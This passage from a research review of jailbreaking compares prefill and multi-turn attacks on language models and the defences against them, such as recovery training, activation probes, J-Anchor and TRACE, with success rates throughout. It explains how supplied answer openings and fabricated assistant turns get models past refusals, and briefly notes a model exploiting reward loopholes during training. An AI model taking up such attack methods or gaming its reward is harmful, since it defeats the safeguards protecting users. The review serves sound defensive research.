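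Most of that lead came from the wording of the target sentence rather than from moving the string. Sockpuppetting needed a slightly different target sentence to work at all, and with the same sentence, the staged version of GCG matched or nearly matched it on Llama and Gemma. Placing the string in the assistant's reply kept a clear advantage only on Qwen. The paper's GCG results were also at the low end of the published range, which runs from 23.7% to 88% for one older Llama model.

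Simple prefills worked better than the optimised string on Llama and Qwen, the two more vulnerable models, and took far less computing time. Finding the string took about 119 hours on a high-end graphics processor for the three models together, compared with about seven for the whole experiment with simple prefills. On Gemma, the string did better, succeeding on 31% of requests compared with 22% for the simple prefills. Gemma often started to comply and then refused, sometimes before finishing a point, which made it harder for any opening to lead to a harmful answer.

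### Two tests of hosted models

Gradients are available only to someone who has the weights. For models behind an API, Li and colleagues, in their 2025 study *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, used an attacker model instead. It reads the target's last answer, rewrites the prefill and tries again, until a judge reports success or the attempts run out. They compared this with a single fixed prefill on the 520 requests in AdvBench. They also tested ReNeLLM, an earlier jailbreak that rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario, both alone and together with the rewritten prefills. A model judge gave these success rates:

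| Target model | Fixed prefill | Rewritten prefill | ReNeLLM alone | ReNeLLM with rewritten prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 85.8% |

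Rewriting the prefill helped a great deal on four of the models but not much on Claude, where ReNeLLM worked better by itself. Claude's answers often stopped after a few words. Li and colleagues suspect that a separate filter cut them off. If so, the low rates are weak evidence of the model's own resistance.

Prefilling still added a lot to another attack, ReNeLLM. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ReNeLLM combined with the fixed prefill succeeded on 72.7% of requests. If the two methods had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 45%. Disguising the request and supplying the opening of the reply evidently reinforce each other, perhaps because a disguised request also gets past the filter.

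A year later, the security company Trend Micro reported much lower success rates in *Sockpuppeting* (2026), by Kien Do. The article uses "sockpuppeting" to mean ordinary prefilling, following an earlier version of Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's paper. It describes a test of 11 models but lists results for only ten. The test consisted of 420 attempts per model, using 14 variants of the attack. Three models never received the prefill because their APIs rejected it. On the other seven, the success rate ranged from 0.5% on GPT-4o mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

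Trend Micro's rate differs from those in the other studies partly because it is an average over single attempts, while Li and colleagues' search and Struppek and colleagues' tests count a request as a success if any attempt works. The 420 attempts are consistent with testing 14 variants on each of 30 prompts. If that was the design, the 66 successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could have come from as few as five prompts (17%) or from all 30 (100%).

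But different counting methods cannot fully explain the gap in results. Struppek and colleagues' five-try success rate on Qwen3 32B was 91.1% with its reasoning skipped, while Trend Micro recorded 14 successes in 420 attempts on the same model. Even if each success came from a different prompt, fewer than half of Trend Micro's 30 prompts succeeded.

The goals were different too. Trend Micro asked for malicious code and for the model's hidden system prompt, and a model can fail to reveal a system prompt for reasons unrelated to safety training. The 14 variants were also fixed, so they did not adapt to refusals as Li and colleagues' attacker model did. Some variants added a fabricated history to the prefill, so the results combine two kinds of attack in one figure.

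Some of the models that accepted a prefill may not have continued it. Li and colleagues excluded GPT-4o because it did not support prefilling, whereas Trend Micro counts it as accepting prefills through Microsoft's Azure service. They could both be right, because a server may accept a conversation that ends with an assistant message, close that message and have the model begin a new one. The prefill is then a fabricated earlier reply instead of the opening of the answer, and the model can start with a refusal. This seems to have happened in one of Do's examples, where GPT-4o's reply starts afresh instead of continuing the supplied text. If some of the self-hosted servers behaved the same way, that would help explain the low figure for Qwen3 32B.

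Do's article reports no results without a prefill, so readers cannot tell how many of the successes needed one. Its examples of malicious code are one-line textbook demonstrations, which some models might have written without a prefill.

The article also concludes that instruction tuning protects against the attack, because the attack succeeded nearly five times as often on Qwen3 32B, which it describes as a base model, as on an instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B (14 successes against three). However, Struppek and colleagues treat both models as instruction-tuned. With all their prefills available, their attacks succeeded on 96.6% of the requests for each model.

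However, the two tests of hosted models gave roughly similar results for Claude. Trend Micro's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.3%, between the rates that Li and colleagues' fixed prefill achieved on the two earlier Sonnets.

### Which services reject prefills

A company that runs its own models can block the attack by checking message order and refusing any request that ends with assistant text. Anthropic dropped support for prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can also return an error for a prefilled message, so code that worked with Haiku 4.5 may break. Anthropic has also been retiring older models that accepted prefills. It withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its API in October 2025 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, though researchers can apply to keep using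 the latter.

An OpenAI engineer, quoted by Do, told developers on the company's forum that there were no plans to allow prefilling because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". In Trend Micro's tests, Amazon's Bedrock service rejected prefills for both models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B, while Google's Vertex AI accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Whether a Vertex AI customer could attempt the attack therefore depended on the model, and a company that moves its software to another service may be exposed to prefill attacks that its old provider blocked.

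Developers lost a useful tool in prefilling. Anthropic had once told them that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" Claude's performance in some cases where it was falling short. For machine-readable output, the main replacement is structured outputs, a feature that guarantees that an answer follows a given format and is therefore more reliable than a prefilled opening brace. Anthropic introduced it as a beta in November 2025 and made it generally available on its own API on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6. To set a tone or keep a character consistent, developers now have to rely on instructions, which a model may follow less closely than text it appears to have written itself.

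The change also broke existing software. In June 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, complained in a post on Google's developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, that more than 70% of requests to Opus 4.6 were failing. According to the error message in the post, the model does not support prefilling and the conversation must end with a user message. The 70% figure is one user's estimate, but the case shows how a tool can depend on prefilling without its users knowing.

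According to Do, checking message order is the strongest defence because it keeps the attack from reaching the model. The check does block prefills, but it covers only the last message. A caller can still invent earlier assistant replies and end with a user message, as in many-shot jailbreaking and the borrowed transcripts of Hao and colleagues.

### Downloaded weights

The check on message order runs on the server, so it cannot protect a model whose weights an attacker has downloaded. According to Do, popular programs for running models locally, such as Ollama and vLLM, don't perform this check by default, though a company that offers an open-weight model to its customers can add it.

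On Bedrock, all 420 of Trend Micro's prefill attempts on each of Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 failed because the service returned an error. When Struppek and colleagues ran the models themselves, prefills succeeded on 98.3% of requests to Llama and 99.4% of requests to a version of DeepSeek-R1. If anyone can download a model, the protection has to be built into its weights before release, by training it to abandon a harmful answer that it appears to have begun.

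## Teaching models to refuse partway through an answer

Qi and colleagues proposed remedying shallow alignment by training a model on harmful answers that switch to refusals partway through, and they tested this method. Later researchers have tried to get the same behaviour without retraining, by intervening while the model generates its answer.

### Recovery examples

A safety recovery example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more likely to come next.

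Qi and colleagues trained the model to minimise

α × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log P(y | z) ],

where E is an average over the training examples. The term on the left is large when the model is unlikely to refuse after the harmful opening. The term on the right is large when the model is unlikely to give its usual answer y to an ordinary request z, which discourages the training from changing anything else. The researchers set α to 0.2. In half of the safety examples k was zero, which gives a normal refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. DeRTa, one of the defences in the Scale AI study, trains on similar examples.

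The researchers could not repeat Meta's original safety training, so they fine-tuned the finished Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests and a set of ordinary ones.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many samples at varied settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

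The training also helped against attacks that supply no part of the answer, as expected if those attacks work by getting the model past its first few tokens. GCG remained the most effective of these attacks, succeeding on about one request in five. The training made the model slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval does not measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, but later studies tested this.

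### Longer prefills

The prefills in this experiment were at most 40 tokens long, well within the 100 tokens covered in training. Zhang and colleagues tested 500-token prefills on a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training. It refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model almost never refused. They argue that recovery training leads to an arms race, because an attacker can always supply more tokens than the training covered.

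Yang and colleagues found that the limit varies between models. With recovery training, Llama 3.1 8B resisted a one-sentence prefill almost completely, but 500-token prefills succeeded on 56% to 66% of requests. On Qwen3.5 4B, the same long prefills succeeded on only 4% to 18%. Training on short harmful openings can therefore help a model resist much longer ones, but not reliably.

Other training methods have also had uneven results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that its staged training improved resistance to prefills and suppressed unsafe tokens deeper into the answer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method mainly for jailbreaks in the prompt. Across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, it cut the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%. On Llama 3 8B, however, the attacks still succeeded at least 83.5%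 of the time, and the paper concludes that some models may need training specifically for prefills.

### Any-Depth Alignment

If the model still has the information that a request is harmful, a defence may only need to make the model use that information when it answers. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that models under a prefill attack represent the request as harmful just as strongly as they do requests they refuse. Restoring the harm signal early in the response partly restored refusal.

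Any-Depth Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025, is a method for making a model refuse partway through an answer without changing its weights. Both versions rely on their finding that the markup opening an assistant message can trigger a refusal even in the middle of a harmful answer.

In the "rethinking" version, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds the assistant markup to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

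The probe version adds the same markup but doesn't generate any extra text. The software reads the model's activations at one of the added tokens and passes them to a linear classifier. If the classifier labels the answer harmful, the software stops it.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss, on four sets of harmful requests with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The probe version kept the refusal rate near 100% for all nine models at every prefill length. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B with 500-token prefills.

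| Defence | Refused or stopped, range over four request sets |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model from Meta | 91.0–94.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate guard model from IBM | 95.6–99.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% |

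On this model, asking whether the answer was harmful worked better than rethinking, but it was much less effective on reasoning models. Rethinking depends on how readily the model refuses in the first place, so it was weaker on a DeepSeek model, where the probe still worked.

Rethinking can work without access to activations. On Claude Sonnet 4, a 100-token prefill cut the refusal rate to below 25%. The researchers could not read the model's activations through Anthropic's API, so they imitated the inserted markup by adding another assistant message after the prefill. This brought the refusal rate back to at least 90% at all prefill lengths.

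The probe's harmful training examples and the test prefills both came from a GPT model that the researchers had jailbroken by fine-tuning, so the probe might have learned to recognise that model's style. Yang and colleagues took their long prefills from a different model, a Gemma 3 with its refusals removed. The original probes still limited the attack success rate to 0.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% on Qwen3 8B.

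The probe raised false alarms on 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 1.3% for Llama Guard 4, 6.2% for rethinking and 8.6% for Granite Guardian. These figures exclude the model's own refusals, which users would also see. Without any added defence, Gemma refused 14.0% of the same prompts.

Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because the software reuses calculations the model has already made. A guard model has to read the whole text again, which took nearly half a second for 10,000 tokens. A few harmful tokens can still reach the user between checks.

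### J-Anchor

The probe stops an answer once it detects that the answer is harmful. J-Anchor instead changes the model's activations so that the model itself switches to refusing. Yang et al. (2026) based this method on their finding that the refusal signal fades during a prefill while the harmfulness signal remains detectable.

J-Anchor first measures both signals at the markup before the answer, which the attacker's prefill has not yet affected. If neither is unusually strong, it leaves the model alone. Otherwise it sets a target and pushes the refusal signal towards it. For one direction in one layer, the push at token t is

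max( 0, ρ × max(R₀, H₀) − Rₜ ),

where R₀ and H₀ are the refusal and harmfulness scores before the answer, and Rₜ is the refusal score now. The scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests, and ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. With invented scores of R₀ = 3 and H₀ = 4, and ρ = 3, the target is 12. If the refusal score has fallen to 1, J-Anchor adds 11.

The researchers describe this as restoring the refusal signal, but the target is at least twice the signal's level before the attack. J-Anchor applies the push throughout the prefill. Once the model is generating its own text, J-Anchor applies it only when the refusal score drops below R₀.

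Tests of J-Anchor used one fixed sentence of agreement and 500-token prefills, on requests from StrongREJECT, AdvBench and HarmBench. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, J-Anchor cut the success rate of the fixed prefill from 54–89% to at most 3.8%, and that of the long prefills from 83–94% to at most 2.5%. Results on Qwen3 8B were somewhat worse, with long prefills still succeeding on 11.5% of StrongREJECT requests.

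False refusals rose a little. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the rate stayed at 7.6% for Llama and rose from 12.0% to 16.0% for Gemma. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound risky, the largest rise was for Qwen3.5, from 11.7% to 17.0%. Without the check that exempts harmless requests, Qwen3.5's accuracy on a sample of MATH-500 problems fell from 87% to 43%.

On most of the models, pushing the activations in random directions worked much less well than pushing them towards refusal, so the direction matters. On Gemma 4, however, random pushes cut the attack success rate to 0.3%, so J-Anchor's perfect score against long prefills there may come more from disrupting the model than from restoring refusal.

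### SafeThinker

SafeThinker (Fang and colleagues, January 2026) uses recovery training as part of a larger system. A classifier attached to the model sorts each input into one of three groups. Inputs that look clearly harmful get a fixed refusal. Those that look harmless go to a "twin", a copy of the model with recovery training, because the classifier often wrongly labels prefilled requests as harmless.

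For uncertain inputs, the original model and the twin both determine the first two tokens of the answer. At each step, the software compares the probabilities that the two models give to their leading candidates. If these differ sharply, it uses the twin's most probable token. If they are similar, it samples from a mixture of the two models, with 80% of the weight on the twin.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SafeThinker cut the success rate of prefills of 10 to 40 tokens from 68.5–81.5% to 3.3–5.5%. Sending every input to the twin cut it further, to 0.6%, so the classifier and the joint decoding made the defence against prefills slightly worse than recovery training alone. They did help with other jailbreaks. For example, DeepInception, which hides a request in nested fictional scenes, succeeded 6.6% of the time against the twin and never against the full system.

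SafeThinker was less effective on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, where the attack success rate fell from about 32% to between 11.5% and 13.6%. All of these prefills were also within the range covered by the twin's training.

The effect on ordinary tasks was small. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 6.56 to 6.39 out of 10, and its accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed. In a separate check on Qwen2.5 7B, the classifier labelled two of 160 MT-Bench inputs as harmful and none of nearly 2,900 database and mathematics questions. These are easy cases, and the paper does not report a false refusal rate on prompts such as those in XSTest, where mistakes are more likely.

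### The defences compared

| Defence | Where it acts | Added cost in use | Longest prefill its developers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Weights | None | 40 tokens |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Reads activations | About 25 ms per check | 2,500 tokens |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | Generates short test continuations | Up to 20 tokens per check | 2,500 tokens |
| J-Anchor | Changes activations | Corrections in the middle layers | 500 tokens |
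| SafeThinker | Weights of the twin, and decoding | Memory for the twin | 40 tokens |

The developers tested their methods with different models, requests and judges, so their results are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues tested most of the methods under the same conditions, along with circuit breakers, which train a model to become incoherent when it starts on a harmful answer. The table shows how often 500-token prefills succeeded on StrongREJECT and how often models wrongly refused harmless requests on XSTest.

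| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | Llama 3.1 8B, false refusals | Qwen3.5 4B, attack success | Qwen3.5 4B, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 7.6% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| Recovery training | 60.1% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.2% | 8.8% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 6.4% | 40.8% | 0% | 48.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 0.3% | 8.4% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
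| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 6.4% |

Much of J-Anchor's large apparent lead depends on how the researchers measured false refusals. The table uses WildGuard, a model trained to label refusals. When they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge the same test, the probe's false-refusal rate on Qwen3.5 fell from 40.8% to 4.8%, below J-Anchor's 6.8%. On Gemma 4 it fell from 60.4% to 12.8%, again below J-Anchor's. The paper does not explain why the two judges' results differ.

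The researchers also put rethinking at a disadvantage by using a broader list of refusal phrases on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, which makes false alarms more likely without helping the method catch attacks. Rethinking's rate on Llama was 11.6% with the DeepSeek judge, still higher than J-Anchor's 7.2%. By both judges' scores, J-Anchor and the probe stop nearly all of the long prefills on these two models. The probe's worst result was 8.8%, on one set of requests. It is unclear from this evidence whether J-Anchor or the probe refuses fewer harmless requests.

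### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used prefills that were not tailored to the defence. A real attacker could look for wording that gets past it, just as Struppek and colleagues used tailored prefills to get past resistant models. Of the four methods, recovery training has faced the most direct test of this kind. Qi and colleagues ran GCG against the retrained model, using its gradients. The attack's success rate was 19.0%, several times that of any prefill they tried.

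Zhang and colleagues tested the probe against four kinds of jailbreak prompt, which succeeded 2.0% of the time on average on Gemma 2 9B. They report no attack that tries to make a harmful answer look harmless to the probe. The SafeThinker paper does not describe an attack aimed at its classifier either, but it acknowledges that an input which convincingly passes as harmless could avoid the joint decoding.

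Yang and colleagues optimised jailbreak prompts against the undefended Qwen3.5, then sent them to the version with J-Anchor. Prompts written by PAIR still worked 21% of the time without a prefill. In a more demanding test, an automated Crescendo attacker adapted its messages to the defended model's replies and finished with a 500-token prefill. It succeeded in 14 of 100 conversations, compared with 89 without J-Anchor.

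Of the 14 conversations that ended in a harmful answer, 13 were among the 16 in which J-Anchor never switched on. It switched on in the other 84, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. An attacker who knew how J-Anchor works would therefore try to keep the request from registering as harmful, which a gradual conversation may do anyway.

### When someone else runs the weights

Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor are additions to the software that runs a model, so they offer no protection when someone downloads the weights and runs them without the addition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which they consider realistic only where the operator controls the server. SafeThinker's classifier and joint decoding have the same limitation, though a developer could release the twin by itself as a model with recovery training.

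A company that controls the server can also reject prefills. The added steps are most useful to a company that wants to keep offering prefilling, or that worries about jailbreak prompts that get the model to begin a harmful answer by itself. They may also suit services that let customers fine-tune a model. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the probe still caught more than 99% of 100-token prefills on Gemma 2 9B. It did less well against AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 2% before the fine-tuning to 44% after it.

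Makers of open-weight models must therefore rely on changes to the weights. These changes are included in the download, but an attacker can remove them with further training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their retrained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 55.2%. The original model had reached 88.9% after the same attack, so recovery training made the attack less effective but did not prevent it.

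Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's ability to refuse partway through an answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained the recovery-trained Gemma for 50 steps on ordinary instructions, its refusal rate under 100-token prefills fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found the opposite on direct requests. After training on a summarisation task, their retrained Llama answered 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original model. The two studies used different models, but the results are compatible if further training preserves refusal at the start of an answer and erases the newer habit of refusing in the middle, a loss that developers would miss if they tested only direct requests.

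Circuit breakers had the best results against long prefills of any method that changes only the weights. But human testers in the Scale AI study jailbroke an earlier model with this kind of training on about half of the behaviours they tried, using an ordinary chat window and no prefill.

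## Defences that judge the whole conversation

Defences against prefilling look for harm in the answer the model is writing. In a multi-turn jailbreak, much of the evidence may be in earlier messages. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant when a colleague's shift ends, then which bakeries near the office deliver, then how to invite twelve people to something without a thirteenth finding out. Together, these ordinary questions describe a surprise party. A filter that checks one message at a time will miss the plan, however accurate it is, because no single message reveals it.

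Observation scope is how much a defence can inspect. In the *SoK* survey, Li and colleagues distinguish between defences that inspect one turn, one whole session, or several sessions together. Only a service that links its records of separate conversations can detect a goal that an attacker has split across them.

Crescendo works even though a chat model has the whole conversation in its input, so access to the earlier messages is not enough. The model, or a program running beside it, also has to judge the messages as a whole. A monitor can do this while the conversation is still going, as Li and colleagues point out, by updating its estimate of the risk after every message and stepping in when the estimate crosses a threshold.

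### Training on multi-turn attacks

One approach is to train a model on many multi-turn attacks that end in refusals. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming, their automated attacker, to build such a dataset, called XGuard-Train. They generated 30,000 conversations, averaging about five turns, from 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories. Where an attack had succeeded, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals. The dataset is 20 times larger than SafeMTData, an earlier dataset from the ActorAttack team.

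They then fine-tuned two small models on ordinary conversations, alone or mixed with one of the safety datasets. For XGuard-Train they used a subset of 14,000 conversations. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs).

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, X-Teaming | Llama 3.1 8B, ActorAttack | Qwen 2.5 7B, X-Teaming | Qwen 2.5 7B, ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 80.5% | 44.0% | 79.2% | 21.4% |
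| With SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each dataset worked best against the attack its own developers had built. XGuard-Train lowered both rates on both models but barely helped Qwen against ActorAttack.

The paper gives two attack success rates for Llama with XGuard-Train under X-Teaming. The text reports 22.6%, as above, while the main results table reports 52.2% and notes that the attacker had up to 50 plans per request. The lower rate presumably comes from a test with fewer plans. If so, the extra plans more than doubled the success rate. The paper's headline improvement of 28.3% over SafeMTData is relative and based on the lower rates.

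The training had little effect on most tests of ordinary ability. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at 59%, and both models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70% to 63%, compared with 33% after training on SafeMTData.

### A boundary for the conversation

A separate filter can decide which messages reach the model without changing the model itself. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) borrow an idea from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft within safe limits. They treat the conversation as a system with a hidden state that changes with each exchange. They aim to define a set of safe states that the conversation never leaves, a property called invariance.

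The method has two learned parts. One, learned from example multi-turn dialogues, represents the state of the conversation and how it changes. The other, a neural barrier function, predicts whether a state is safe. When a new message arrives, the method uses both to estimate the state the message would lead to, and blocks the message if that state would be unsafe. The same message can therefore be allowed at one point in a conversation and blocked at another.

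Invariance is guaranteed in real conversations only if the learned parts describe those conversations accurately. An attack unlike the training dialogues could produce a harmful answer while the estimated state stays inside the boundary.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested this filter and a model trained on XGuard-Train against seven multi-turn attacks, with 120 harmful requests per attack. They also tested their own defence, TRACE, which is unrelated to the method of the same name for training attackers. They tested all the defences on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

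| Attack | No defence | XGuard-Train | Barrier filter | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 79.2% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 37.5% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 23.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
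| Average | 74.9% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

The barrier filter stopped nearly all ICON attacks, which place a request inside an authoritative-looking framework, but it hardly affected X-Teaming or Foot-in-the-Door. This is consistent with the filter's boundary fitting some styles of attack and not others. XGuard-Train helped against every attack, but X-Teaming still succeeded on more than half of the requests, even though X-Teaming had generated the training conversations.

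Both defences also made the model less helpful on PHTest, a set of 2,077 harmless prompts that look harmful. The undefended model fully answered 93.2% of them, compared with 83.3% after XGuard-Train and 82.5% with the filter. On the smaller XSTest, neither defence lowered the share by more than 1.2 percentage points, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed most of this drop.

TRACE has the model write a short assessment before each reply. The model lists which of 11 signs of manipulation it finds in the conversation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the user's intent and the best case for a harmful one, and scores how plausible each is. It uses these to set a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5. The model learns this from about 4,000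 attack conversations and 3,000 harmless ones, 600 of which deal with sensitive subjects.

TRACE did much better than the other two defences and answered as many harmless prompts as the undefended model. But it had an advantage because its training conversations came from five of the seven attacks. The two attacks missing from its training data, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, still succeeded less often against TRACE than against the other defences, though AMA succeeded on only about five fewer requests against TRACE than against XGuard-Train.

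The defence also fails more often when an attacker keeps trying. AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-message attack that develops its own strategies, succeeded at least once on 11.7% of requests within three attempts and on 38.3% within ten.

### THRD: a running score for risk

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) needs no training. It combines three assessments, each made by prompting a language model. The first scores the current message from 1 to 5 for risk. The second judges whether the whole conversation is heading towards harm. The third checks whether the model's last reply, even if acceptable in itself, could help someone cause harm later.

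The score for message i is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αH² + βE²),

where R is the risk of the current message, H comes from the assessment of the history and E from the assessment of the last reply. H and E are zero if the assessment found nothing wrong and a fixed positive number if it did. The bracket shrinks as R rises, so the history matters most when the current message looks harmless. If the score has not fallen over three consecutive messages, THRD adds a further penalty. A score up to 2.0 gets a normal answer, a score up to 3.5 gets an answer under extra safety instructions, and anything higher gets a refusal.

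Suppose, with invented settings, that the square root is 2 when both assessments flag a problem. A message with R = 3 scores 3 in an innocent conversation, and the model answers it carefully. In a suspicious conversation, the same message scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the model refuses.

After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. This stops an attacker from rewording the request until something works.

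The researchers ran X-Teaming and Tempest live against two small models, so the attacker could react to each reply.

| | Qwen2.5 7B, undefended | Qwen2.5 7B, THRD | Llama 3 8B, undefended | Llama 3 8B, THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming on HarmBench | 100% | 4.0% | 86.7% | 1.6% |
| X-Teaming on AdvBench | 98.0% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Tempest on HarmBench | 84.3% | 2.1% | 84.7% | 0.6% |
| Tempest on AdvBench | 90.0% | 0.5% | 73.0% | 1.0% |
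| False refusals on XSTest | 9.6% | 12.4% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

These rates are very low for attacks that usually succeed. Part of the protection comes from scoring each message. When the assessments of the history and the last reply were both removed, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama 3 was 33.3%, well below the undefended rate but about 20 times the rate with the full system. Those two assessments therefore stopped most of the attacks that message scoring missed.

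The order of the earlier messages mattered less than their content. When Ma and colleagues shuffled these messages before the assessment, Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. With 100 requests, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

THRD refused the opening message in 18.0% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29.1% on Llama, and caught most of the others on the second message. A second message might look suspicious even by itself, so this doesn't prove, as the researchers claim, that a defence needs to follow the conversation. Their test without the history is better evidence. They acknowledge that an attack which spread its aim over a much longer conversation would be harder to catch.

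On a single consumer graphics card, the assessments added about 15 seconds per message with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama, mostly because one assessment rereads the entire conversation history.

The permanent refusal is harder to justify outside high-security settings. XSTest consists of single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a mistake would end a harmless conversation. If each message in a conversation on a sensitive subject had a 3% chance of a false alarm, about a quarter of ten-message conversations would end early. Ma and colleagues accept that the rule may be too strict for general use and suggest a way for conversations to recover. The rule works only if the service keeps its own record of refusals, so that a caller can't delete them.

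### ShallowDefend: deciding before replying

*ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026 by researchers mostly at Microsoft, makes use of shallow safety alignment by placing an explicit decision at the start of the answer, whereas Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the alignment. Before every reply, the model writes one line on what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then another on whether it will comply or refuse. The reply depends on these two lines.

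The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning on an equal mixture of attacks and ordinary conversations. They already knew which conversations were attacks, so a simple rule could assign the reward:

R = 1 if the decision on the last turn is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise.

Training uses no judge, so the model cannot learn a judge's mistakes. The model must write a reply, since it could otherwise earn the reward by deciding correctly and then saying nothing. The team had to close a second loophole by limiting the length of each reply. Without the limit, the model wrote long answers to the easy early messages and used up its allowance before the difficult last one.

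The table shows results on multi-turn attacks, judged by GPT-5 mini, and on two sets of harmless prompts. MHJ is the collection of human attacks from the Scale AI study.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, attacks based on AdvBench | 45.5% | 1.2% | 50.8% | 2.9% |
| ASR, attacks based on HarmBench | 37.5% | 0.5% | 47.5% | 2.4% |
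| ASR, MultiBreak | 40.2% | 3.4% | 76.2% | 2.4% |
| ASR, CoSafe | 15.1% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 0.7% |
| ASR, MHJ | 62.0% | 41.5% | 77.7% | 24.8% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| False refusals, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

After the training, automated attacks almost never succeeded, but human attacks still worked on Llama about 40% of the time. A second version, rewarded by a model judge and allowed to steer the user towards something safe, reduced that to 28.9% on Llama but did worse than the first version on Qwen. The researchers don't know why the two models differed in which version did better.

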